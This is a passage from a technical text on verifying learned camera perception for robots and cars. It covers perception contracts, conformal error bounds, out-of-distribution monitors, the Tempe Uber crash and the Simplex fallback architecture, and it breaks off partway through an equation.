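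The competition includes attempts to describe more natural changes. In one set of problems, the camera moves or turns very slightly in an indoor scene, for example moving 0.00001 metres. The delivery robot travels that far in five millionths of a second, and 20,000 times as far between two frames.

Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the pictures. In the road-picture problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether a network's distance estimate stays close to the requested distance, which is much nearer to what a robot builder wants to know. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 12 of the 21 properties. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it excludes a dark coat in front of a dark door if the generator never learned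 to draw one. The generator can also draw a vehicle at the wrong distance.

Some useful properties can be stated without defining what a person is. For instance, the guard should give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. Checking this requires comparing runs of the same network, which the format for competition problems began to support in 2026. Consistency is not enough by itself, however, because a guard that always outputs "no" would pass.

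Research on image robustness has a simple objective, which is to make a classifier label an altered picture the same way as the original. Yet Carlini reports that after ten years and about 9,000 papers, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had hardly improved in the last four of those years. He expects more trouble in areas where researchers cannot even write down the objective, because nobody will be able to check a claimed solution. That worry is reasonable for a requirement like "detects every person", although a builder who accepts a statistical target can still measure progress towards it.

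### Looking inside the features

Tests and proofs treat the encoder mainly as a function from pictures to outputs. Researchers inspect features to try to learn which properties of a picture the numbers represent, and so which mistakes are likely.

If the builder already knows what to look for, a small trained head is the simplest tool. Dong and colleagues, for example, used linear layers to recover properties of a scene. This method can't find properties that nobody thought to label.

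A sparse autoencoder looks for such properties without labels. A single feature often responds to several unrelated things, so the method rewrites the feature list z as a longer list a in which most entries are zero for any given picture:

a = max(0, Ez + c), ẑ = Da

Training adjusts E, c and D to reduce ‖z − ẑ‖² + λΣaᵢ, while the encoder stays frozen. The first term is small when the reconstruction ẑ is close to z, and the second favors using few entries of a. The program also has to limit the size of D's columns, or it could shrink the second term just by scaling a down and D up. A researcher then looks at the pictures that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry, for example "reflective vest".

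For a linear head, the result shows what contributed to each decision. If dᵢ is column i of D, then

w·z = Σ aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(z − ẑ)

Suppose the guard reports a person when w·z exceeds 2. In one daytime picture, an entry named "upright figure" contributes 1.1, "daylight" contributes 0.9, other named entries add 0.2, and the unexplained remainder is 0.1. The total is 2.3, so the guard reports the person. Without the daylight entry, the total would be 1.4, which suggests that the guard could miss the same person at night. The builder can set that entry to zero and confirm that the output changes, but should then test the guard on pictures of people taken at night, because real darkness changes many entries at once.

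The main weakness is the unexplained remainder, which can be as large as ‖w‖·‖z − ẑ‖. With ‖w‖ = 4 and a reconstruction error of 0.5, it could contribute up to 2 points, equal to the whole threshold. Rare properties are the most likely to end up in the remainder, because leaving them out hardly increases the average training loss. The entries' names are also uncertain. An entry that someone named "person" after looking at its 20 strongest pictures may also respond, more weakly, to coats on hooks.

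Failing to find an entry for a backdoor trigger is weak evidence too that there is no backdoor, because the autoencoder would probably have no separate entry for a trigger that never appeared in its training pictures. Checking 16,000 entries for one minute each would also take about 270 hours, although a builder could start with the entries that contribute most to the guard.

Inspection is therefore a good way to find possible faults, which tests can then confirm. It does not show what fraction of faults it misses, and unlike a verifier, it does not cover every input in a set.

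### Auditing for shortcuts

A shortcut audit changes one property of a scene, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the outputs. For the delivery robot, the builder could photograph 1,000 people twice each, once with the corridor lights on and once with them dimmed. If dimming changes the guard's output from "yes" to "no" for 40 people and from "no" to "yes" for 4, the miss rate rises by 3.6 percentage points. If the light made no difference, the 44 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten million audits. Paired pictures make the effect much easier to detect than pictures of two separate groups would, because each person's clothing and posture are the same in both pictures.

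To find out which part of the system causes the sensitivity to light, the builder can train a new linear head on a set of pictures in which, at each light level, half show people and half show empty corridors. If the sensitivity disappears, the old head had learned a shortcut from unbalanced pictures. If it persists, the encoder may be mixing brightness with the evidence for a person, as Salman and colleagues' results on inherited bias would suggest. A larger head might still separate the two. If it can't, the builder probably needs a different encoder or some fine-tuning. These experiments take little compute because every new head can use the same stored features.

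An audit covers only the properties the auditor chooses to vary, and how noticeable a change looks is a poor guide to how much it matters. In Srivastava and colleagues' simulated houses, the agent trained from scratch coped well with new lighting but often failed when the goal object was replaced, a much less visible change. That agent would have passed an audit that varied only the lighting.

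## Verifying the whole system when perception can err

The delivery robot's distance head could pass every module test and still leave the robot unsafe, because the outcome depends on how the robot uses each reading. A reading 3 m too long is harmless when the person is 20 m away, but can cause a collision when they are 3 m away. Small error rates also add up. If each frame has an independent 0.1% chance of a bad reading, a 50-frame encounter has a 4.9% chance of at least one. Each reading also affects the next image, because a robot that steers left after a wrong reading may reach a position where nobody has tested the camera.

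Engineers describe this loop with an equation for the state of the world at each step:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, K(P(s_t, e_t)))

Here s_t contains positions and speeds, and e_t describes surroundings such as the lighting. P is perception, including the camera, the frozen encoder and the head. The controller K turns P's estimate into an action, and F is the physics that produces the next state. A module test examines only P, but safety depends on the whole sequence of states.

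### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never predicted her path correctly. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

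The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an object of unknown type, classified as "other", would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
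| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although a steady "pedestrian" classification might have let it predict the crossing from her measured velocity.

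The car had enough time to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was that far from the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before impact, when the system had already been detecting her for 3.5 seconds. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to then delay emergency braking for another second in case of a false alarm.

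This was an interface failure. The sensors kept supplying her position, but the rule that linked classification to path prediction discarded her past positions each time the label changed. The system would have scored well on a test that checked only whether it had detected an object there. The car combined lidar, radar and cameras, and almost all the classifications in the timeline came from lidar, so the crash is not evidence about frozen pre-trained encoders.

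Problems outside the interface also contributed to the crash. The operator who was supposed to take over was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim and covers several changes together, so it does not show how much keeping the position history would have helped on its own.

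The delivery robot could have a similar fault. Suppose its controller estimated a person's speed from successive distance readings and started again each time "person present" switched off for one frame. If that guard kept flickering, the controller might never estimate the speed.

### What a perception contract requires

A perception contract states how wrong perception may be without making the system unsafe. It is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that one part works if its inputs meet stated conditions, then check that the other parts supply inputs that meet them.

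Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and let E be the range of surroundings that the contract covers. For each state s, the contract M(s) is the set of estimates that perception is allowed to output. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: P(s, e) ∈ M(s) for every s in R and every e in E.
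- Correctness: F(s, K(y)) ∈ R for every s in R and every y in M(s).

The safety proof works one step at a time. If the system starts in R, conformance guarantees that the first estimate is in M(s₀), and correctness then guarantees that the next state, s₁, is in R. The same argument applies to s₁ and every later state. The proof holds for any number of steps because it allows for the worst permitted error at each one.

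Engineers can prove correctness without analysing the encoder, because correctness depends only on the controller and the physics. In practice, they can usually only test conformance, which depends on how the encoder handles real pictures. Freezing the encoder keeps those test results relevant as long as the surroundings stay within E.

### The delivery robot's braking distance

Let d be the true distance to a stationary person, d̂ the robot's estimate, v its speed and b = 1 m/s² its braking deceleration. Suppose the contract is |d̂ − d| ≤ 0.5 m. From 2 m/s, the robot needs v²/(2b) = 2 m to stop. A delay of 0.1 s adds 0.2 m, so the robot must respond while the person is at least 2.2 m away. Because the estimate may be 0.5 m too long, the robot must brake when the estimate reaches 2.7 m.

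To prove that this rule works, let R contain all states with d ≥ v²/(2b), meaning that the robot still has room to stop. Two cases cover every permitted error:

- If d̂ is above 2.7 m, then d is above 2.2 m. The robot can drive on for 0.1 s at up to 2 m/s and still have more than the 2 m it needs.
- If d̂ is 2.7 m or less, the robot brakes. In a time t it covers vt − bt²/2. Its stopping distance falls from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b), which is a reduction of exactly the same size. If it had enough room before, it still has enough.

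The 0.1 s has to cover all the time from when the camera takes a picture that leads the robot to keep driving until the brakes can respond to the next picture. If the camera takes a picture every 0.1 s and the computer needs another 0.1 s to process each one, the threshold rises to 2.9 m.

The margin makes the robot brake earlier than it usually needs to. If the estimate is 0.5 m too short, the robot brakes at a true distance of 3.2 m and stops 1.2 m from the person.

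The proof requires only that the estimate be 2.7 m or less whenever the true distance is 2.2 m or less. It doesn't use the limit on readings that are too short, or any limit on errors at long range. A head can therefore meet the requirement even if it is 5 m wrong about somebody 20 m away. But a head with an average error of 10 cm fails if it occasionally estimates 2.8 m for somebody 2.2 m away.

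The result also depends on the floor and on whether the person is moving. If a wet floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 2.5 m and the threshold to 3.2 m. The contract assumes a stationary person, so it gives no guarantee for somebody who is walking. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 3.15 m during the delay and the two seconds of braking, so the robot has to start braking when the estimated distance is 5.85 m.

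### When the person is not detected

Suppose the robot fails to detect the person in the dark coat, and the distance head outputs 20 m when the person is 2.2 m away. Conformance requires an error of at most 0.5 m, but the error is 17.8 m, so the proof no longer applies, and the robot keeps driving at 2 m/s. Increasing the error margin to 1 m would not help.

A builder can allow for short gaps in detection. The robot travels 0.2 m during each missed frame, so a contract that permits up to five missed frames in a row needs a threshold of 3.7 m. This protects against flicker, but the detector could miss the dark coat for the whole approach. If the robot starts braking only 1 m from the person, it hits them at 1.4 m/s.

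Distance statistics can hide missed detections if the builder calculates them only for people the module detected. If the module detects 99 of 100 people, the largest recorded error might be only 0.5 m, even though the contract fails for the person it missed. The builder has to count an undetected person as an infinite distance error.

### Measuring the error bound

One way to set the bound is to divide the operational domain into regions and measure the errors in each. If the estimate is at most 0.3 m too long in bright corridors and 0.8 m too long in dim ones, the robot can brake when the estimate falls to 2.5 m in bright corridors and 3.0 m in dim ones. It then needs a reliable way to tell which region it is in, such as a separate light sensor.

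Errors in use can be larger than any seen in a test. If the test covered 300 independent encounters in one region, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar encounters will exceed the largest error observed.

Earlier perception contracts used error bounds that varied with the state, and researchers applied them to lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that adjusts a contract using both test data and the safety requirement. They used it to analyse one system that lands an aircraft and another that flies a drone through gates, and identified conditions in which the proof holds and others, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. A builder can exclude the unsafe conditions from the operational domain or improve perception for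 them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error bound from test data without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The builder records one score for each of n calibration encounters. For the delivery robot, the score could be the largest overestimate of distance in any frame of the encounter. Using one score per encounter avoids counting similar frames as independent tests.

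Let α be the acceptable failure rate. The builder sorts the scores from smallest to largest and chooses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the bound q. If k is greater than n, there are too few encounters and q is infinite.

The guarantee requires the calibration encounters and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. Independent encounters from the same distribution meet this condition. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it is no larger than q is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

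With 199 encounters and α = 0.01, k is 198 and q is the second-largest score. If that score is 0.5 m, the robot can use the 2.7 m threshold, and the bound will hold in 99% of new encounters. An undetected person has an infinite score. If there is one such person among the 199, q is still finite, but if there are two, q is infinite and no braking threshold gives the guarantee.

The 99% is an average over encounters, so it can hide a rare condition in which the bound always fails. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the builder may have been lucky with this one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version that replaces α with

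ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and takes the score in position ⌈n(1 − ᾱ)⌉. The bound then has the required failure rate with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. For δ = 0.01, this takes more than 900 encounters if α is 5% and about 23,000 if α is 1%.

### How a new policy can break the guarantee

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a robot, because its policy helps determine which pictures it receives. Suppose the builder calibrates the delivery robot while it drives down the middle of the corridor, and the resulting error bound makes it slow down earlier and keep closer to the wall. The camera now shows people from different angles, and people may move differently around a slower robot. The old and new scores therefore come from different distributions. If the builder recalibrates, the bound changes again, and so does the robot's behaviour.

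Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this circular problem for a car and a pedestrian who decides whether to cross based on how the car drives. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls it an "endogenous distribution shift". Changes that the robot does not cause can also break the guarantee. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantees for planning hold only when the deployment environment matches the one the data came from.

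One solution is to calibrate for every position the robot might choose. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3DETR, a pre-trained network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. Each calibration room's score is the amount the boxes must grow to enclose all the real obstacles from every position in a fixed sample. A new policy can change the robot's route through a room, but it doesn't change the score, which is the worst case over all the sampled positions. The method still requires the rooms to be exchangeable, but not the pictures along the route.

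Larger boxes leave less space to drive through, so the robot recovers some by combining its views and treating a place as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes from every view so far. In 100 new simulated rooms with chairs, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below each limit that Dixit and colleagues set, while a version calibrated on the average over positions exceeded every limit. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot with 30 arrangements of chairs. The method assumes that obstacles do not move, so it would not cover people in the delivery robot's corridors.

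Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much each policy update can change the scores. If a change of size Δ in the robot's controls can move a person's path by at most βΔ, the bound has to increase from q to at least q + βΔ for the new policy. For example, if a small speed change can shift people's paths by up to 0.2 m, a bound of 0.5 m becomes 0.7 m until the builder collects data with the new policy. It is reasonable to assume such a limit for some kinds of movement, but harder to justify it for image errors, because a small change of position can bring a reflection into view and change the features a lot.

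Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those the new policy will meet. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, and camera images are an extreme example. Other methods adjust the bound continuously during operation. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the guarantee for one of these methods covers only the long-run average, so it offers little protection if errors are concentrated in the week after a policy update.

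The builder can also check whether an old error model still fits a new building. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded runs to estimate a range for the probability of each perception error. A program then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run within those ranges. With data from the new building, the builder calculates the probability that the building's true error probabilities lie inside the old ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both much simpler than an office building.

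### Using the bound while the robot runs

Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which Dean and colleagues proposed for learned perception, build the error bound into the controller. An ordinary barrier function B is zero or positive in safe states, and the controller keeps B's rate of change at or above −κB, where κ is a positive constant. B can then approach zero but not cross it. The measurement-robust version ensures that this condition holds for every measurement error within the bound.

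For the delivery robot, B = d − v²/(2b) is the room left over after stopping. If the robot slows at rate a, and we ignore the delay, the condition becomes

v(1 − a/b) ≤ κ(d̂ − 0.5 − v²/(2b))

At 2 m/s, with a distance estimate of 3.5 m and κ = 1 per second, the robot must decelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more. Without the error margin, 0.25 m/s² would be enough. The robot therefore starts slowing gently before it has to brake fully, but the guarantee still fails if the robot doesn't detect a person.

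Miao and colleagues correct the estimate and leave the controller as it is. The robot cannot check a contract directly during operation, because M(s) depends on the true state, which the robot does not know. They therefore use the contract in reverse:

M⁻¹(y) = {s : y ∈ M(s)}

This set contains every state that could have produced the estimate y. The system picks the riskiest state that is in both this set and R, and the controller treats it as the true state. If the delivery robot estimates 3.0 m and the contract allows an error of 0.5 m, the true distance is between 2.5 and 3.5 m, so the controller receives 2.5 m. An earlier paper, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), also describes a method that learns to predict the error from the perceived value so that later parts of a system can compensate for it.

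Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system never leaves R under three assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception. The contract must cover all of the module's errors. Any action that keeps a riskier state safe must also keep a less risky one safe. This last condition suits braking, because braking hard enough for a person at 2.5 m is also enough for one at 3.5 m. Steering is more difficult because, if a car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge could take it over the other.

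The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Two networks, YOLOv8n and LaneNet, detected the vehicle and the lane markings, and a depth camera helped convert their outputs into distances. The researchers had fine-tuned both networks on simulated images beforehand, but the correction treats them as black boxes, so a builder could also use it with a frozen module.

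To learn M⁻¹, they drove for three hours in 20 kinds of weather, collected 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. The network's weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives different possible states. These states form the set.

The tests combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the two networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and kept the nine safe. On average, those 33 runs took 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

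The controllers differed only in how they steered, but this had a large effect on the results:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three used the same perception networks on the same roads and in the same weather, so a module accuracy score could not have predicted this difference. Seven of the 12 remaining failures happened on the left-hand curve.

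Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 failures to states that the learned set did not include. The proof requires the set to contain the true state 100% of the time, but on held-out data it did so 91.2% of the time. The guarantee therefore did not apply to the system they tested. The 73% is an experimental result from one simulator, mostly in weather that the researchers chose to be extreme.

Missed detections are a problem for this method too. If the guard can miss a person at any distance, M⁻¹("nobody") includes both an empty corridor and a person right in front of the robot. Choosing the riskiest state would make the robot brake in every empty corridor. To keep moving safely, the robot needs either more information, such as a laser scan, or a backup controller that takes over when perception becomes unreliable.

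Some systems learn a safety rule directly from the features, without estimating a distance. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate whether a robot could still avoid failure from its current state. They compared frozen, fine-tuned and newly trained encoders in four simulated environments. Fine-tuning substantially improved collision avoidance, and an encoder trained for the task could match or beat the frozen ones. But fine-tuning changed the features, so they could no longer use the prediction model they had trained on the frozen encoder. These filters are harder to check with a contract, because nobody has defined the correct feature values.

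### Verifying the loop with generated pictures

Engineers can include the camera in a proof by replacing it with an image generator, like the one in the verification competition's road-image problems. A verifier takes a small range of starting states and calculates every image the generator could produce, every estimate and action that could follow, and every possible next state. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any possible state is unsafe.

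Katz and colleagues used this approach in 2022 for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A small network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from 8 × 16 pixel images, and a controller used these estimates to steer. The team divided the possible starting positions and headings into a 128 × 128 grid and tried to verify the system for each cell.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies a stronger method to a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle. The study divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used a generator to simulate pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A cell is "verified" if no starting state in it can lead to failure, whatever pictures the generator produces, and "falsified" if the program found at least one unsafe run.

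| Pictures and method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method verified 3,867 more greyscale cells than the earlier one. The step-by-step calculation accounted for 2,208 of these, and tighter bounds and smaller subproblems accounted for another 551. For 1,105 cells, the program worked backwards, calculating which states could lead to a collision and then showing that the car could not reach them. The researchers have not yet analysed most of the unresolved colour cells.

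The colour results use a new generator whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of those conditions. Earlier generators took random numbers with no clear physical meaning as inputs. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the new generator on simulated pictures, however, and have no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

The perception network also limits what they can verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 weights, but only 55 with a similar-sized network that uses attention, the mechanism vision transformers use to combine information from different patches. With a larger attention network of 1.73 million weights, they verified 10. The larger network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the other two. The smallest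 DINOv3 is a vision transformer with about 12 times as many weights as that network, so a perception contract with a tested error bound is currently the more practical option for a robot that uses a DINOv3 model.

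## Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

A run-time monitor looks for indirect signs of trouble, such as an image unlike those in the training set, because the delivery robot cannot check its perception contract directly while driving. When the monitor finds such a sign, the robot can slow down or hand control to a simpler fallback controller.

### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

Most monitors turn each picture into a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

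The simplest score is the highest class probability, max_k p_k, computed by applying the softmax function to the head's category scores s_k. A low value suggests an unfamiliar picture. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the category scores, so a strange picture can get the same highest probability as an ordinary one. Suppose the guard's category scores for "person" and "nobody" are 10 and 4 for an ordinary picture, and 3 and −3 for a strange one. The highest probability is 99.8% for both pictures.

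The energy score keeps the information that this calculation loses:

E(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(s_k/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, the two pictures score 10.0 and 3.0, so a threshold between them would catch the strange one. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) explains that energy adds up the evidence for all categories rather than relying on the single best match. The score works only if strange pictures produce low values, which ordinary training does not ensure.

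Distance scores use the encoder's features directly. If μ is the average feature list of the training pictures and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new picture is

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This measures each deviation against the feature's normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and both are 2 units from their averages. The first adds 1 to D and the second adds 16. If the builder has category labels, the monitor can measure the distance to the nearest category's average instead. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest stored training pictures rather than to an average, but storing them takes more memory.

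### Missed warnings and false alarms

A stricter threshold causes more false alarms but misses fewer unfamiliar pictures. A common measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

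Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 suits a robot very well. FPR@95 uses a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures, which would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 3 apart. The AUROC is then a high 0.983, and at the 95% threshold the monitor misses only 9% of unfamiliar pictures. If the builder tolerates only one false alarm an hour, the monitor misses 85% of unfamiliar pictures.

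The two measures can rank monitors differently. When *ClusterMine* (2025) tested several scores on a large CLIP encoder, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly better average AUROC than the highest raw category score (90.1% compared with 89.7%), but it accepted more unfamiliar pictures at the 95% threshold (56.7% compared with 45.2%).

The builder can make false alarms less disruptive. If an alarm only slows the delivery robot to 1 m/s, its braking distance falls from 2 m to 0.5 m and nobody has to come and restart it. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.4 m at full speed. It would also do little against a false alarm that persists because consecutive frames look alike.

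An unfamiliar picture also does not always lead to a wrong output. The monitor may flag new carpets as unfamiliar even when the guard works perfectly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that counting false alarms requires independent labels of actual failures, so a set of unfamiliar photographs is not enough.

### Tests on strong encoders

Larger encoders make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied Mahalanobis distance to three sizes of frozen DINOv3 without category labels. The familiar pictures came from 200 ImageNet categories, and the unfamiliar pictures came from two collections chosen to be difficult. AUROC rose from 0.714 with the smallest encoder to 0.865 with the largest on one collection, and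 from 0.700 to 0.908 on the other. With the largest encoder, a more elaborate detector did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve.

A harder test casts doubt on that conclusion. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One was a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They combined 21 scores with eight classifiers, two of them linear heads on frozen encoders. The table gives the share of these pictures that the monitor accepted at the 95% threshold.

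| Score | Frozen DINOv2, 1.1 billion weights | Frozen DINOv3, 6.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.9% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalised features | 69.5% | 64.4% |

The last score scales every feature list to the same length and subtracts the distance to the average of all training pictures. Its result of 64.4% was the best for any of the eight classifiers. For the larger DINOv3, these two adjustments changed the result from nearly the worst to the best, so the choice of score still matters a great deal. The ranking of scores also changes with the test pictures. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a smaller DINOv2 let through an average of 28.3% of unfamiliar pictures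 with nearest neighbours and 52.3% with energy, which reverses the order above.

The delivery robot does not need to tell one fish from another, so 64.4% is probably too pessimistic for it. With the same DINOv3 encoder, the best score for each collection accepted only 1.4% of a set of plant pictures and 18.1% of NINCO, one of the two collections that Barkley and colleagues used. Still, given these figures, a low error rate on obviously strange pictures gives little assurance about subtly strange ones.

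Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar pictures can make test results misleading. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained detectors on features from classifiers, using familiar pictures and several collections of unfamiliar ones. They tested the detectors on new pictures from a collection used in training and on a collection left out of it. A linear detector's AUROC was lower on the left-out collection, falling from 98.9% to 91.7% for ImageNet classifiers and from 94.5% to 74.7% for classifiers of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. On CIFAR-100, a simple formula that used no unfamiliar pictures reached 80.8%, outperforming the trained detector on the left-out collection.

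A detector trained on photographs of forklifts and open umbrellas might do very well on other forklifts and umbrellas but badly on a child in a costume. The delivery robot's builder should therefore keep whole kinds of strange object out of the training photographs and test the detector on those. Choosing one setting on a separate validation set appears to be safe, since Lee and Kang found no inflated results when they did that.

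### Failures that the monitor shares

All these scores depend on the frozen encoder. If it gives an image of a person in a dark coat the same features as a familiar image of an empty corridor, the scores will also be the same, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

A monitor can miss an unfamiliar picture even when the encoder has kept the information needed to detect it. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested SigLIP 2 with a score that compares a picture with the names of the known categories and with a list of names of other things. The monitor accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar pictures when a language model generated that list, but only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct names for the unfamiliar objects. A real monitor cannot have the correct names in advance, but the result shows that the features contained enough information to detect most of these pictures.

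As with two judges of success, a second channel helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose two ways of detecting a person each miss 1% of people. If the misses were independent, both would miss 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause that disables both. With p as the miss rate of each channel and β as the share due to the common cause,

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.11%

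That is about 11 times the rate for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third channel with the same weakness would lower the total only to 0.10%, while halving β would lower it much further.

The builder can estimate β by counting joint misses. In 10,000 encounters, both channels would miss the same person about once if they were independent, but about 11 times in this example. Common causes other than a frozen encoder, such as dirt on a shared lens, a power failure or a mistake in the program that crops the pictures, can also disable both channels.

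A monitor can also use measurements that do not come from the camera. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance designed one for a self-parking car. They began with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, traced the conditions that could cause it, and chose measurable ones such as light, fog, rain and speed. A probabilistic model combines these conditions with evidence about the network and its training data to estimate how far the object detector can be trusted at that moment.

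The delivery robot could do something similar with a cheap light sensor, which would warn of dim corridors even if the encoder's features looked normal. But such a monitor covers only the conditions on its list, and the builder has to set the limits well. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined their limits automatically from simulated runs. One resulting rule puts the car outside its operational domain when the sun is low and the vehicle lighting is above about 60 lux, but not when the lighting is weaker. This may reflect glare or an accident of the simulation.

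### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can also accept that the learned component will sometimes fail without warning, and limit the harm it can do. The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple, well-understood backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor only has to detect when the system is approaching a state from which the backup could not recover, without diagnosing why the learned controller is failing.

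Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. Both used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to run the learned controller in one domain and keep the monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors in another. A crash or a break-in on the learned side therefore could not disable them. The monitor could also switch to the backup if the neural network's answer arrived late.

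The first system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network did the balancing, and the backup was a standard linear controller. The researchers calculated a region of states from which the backup could bring the pendulum back upright:

xᵀPx < 1

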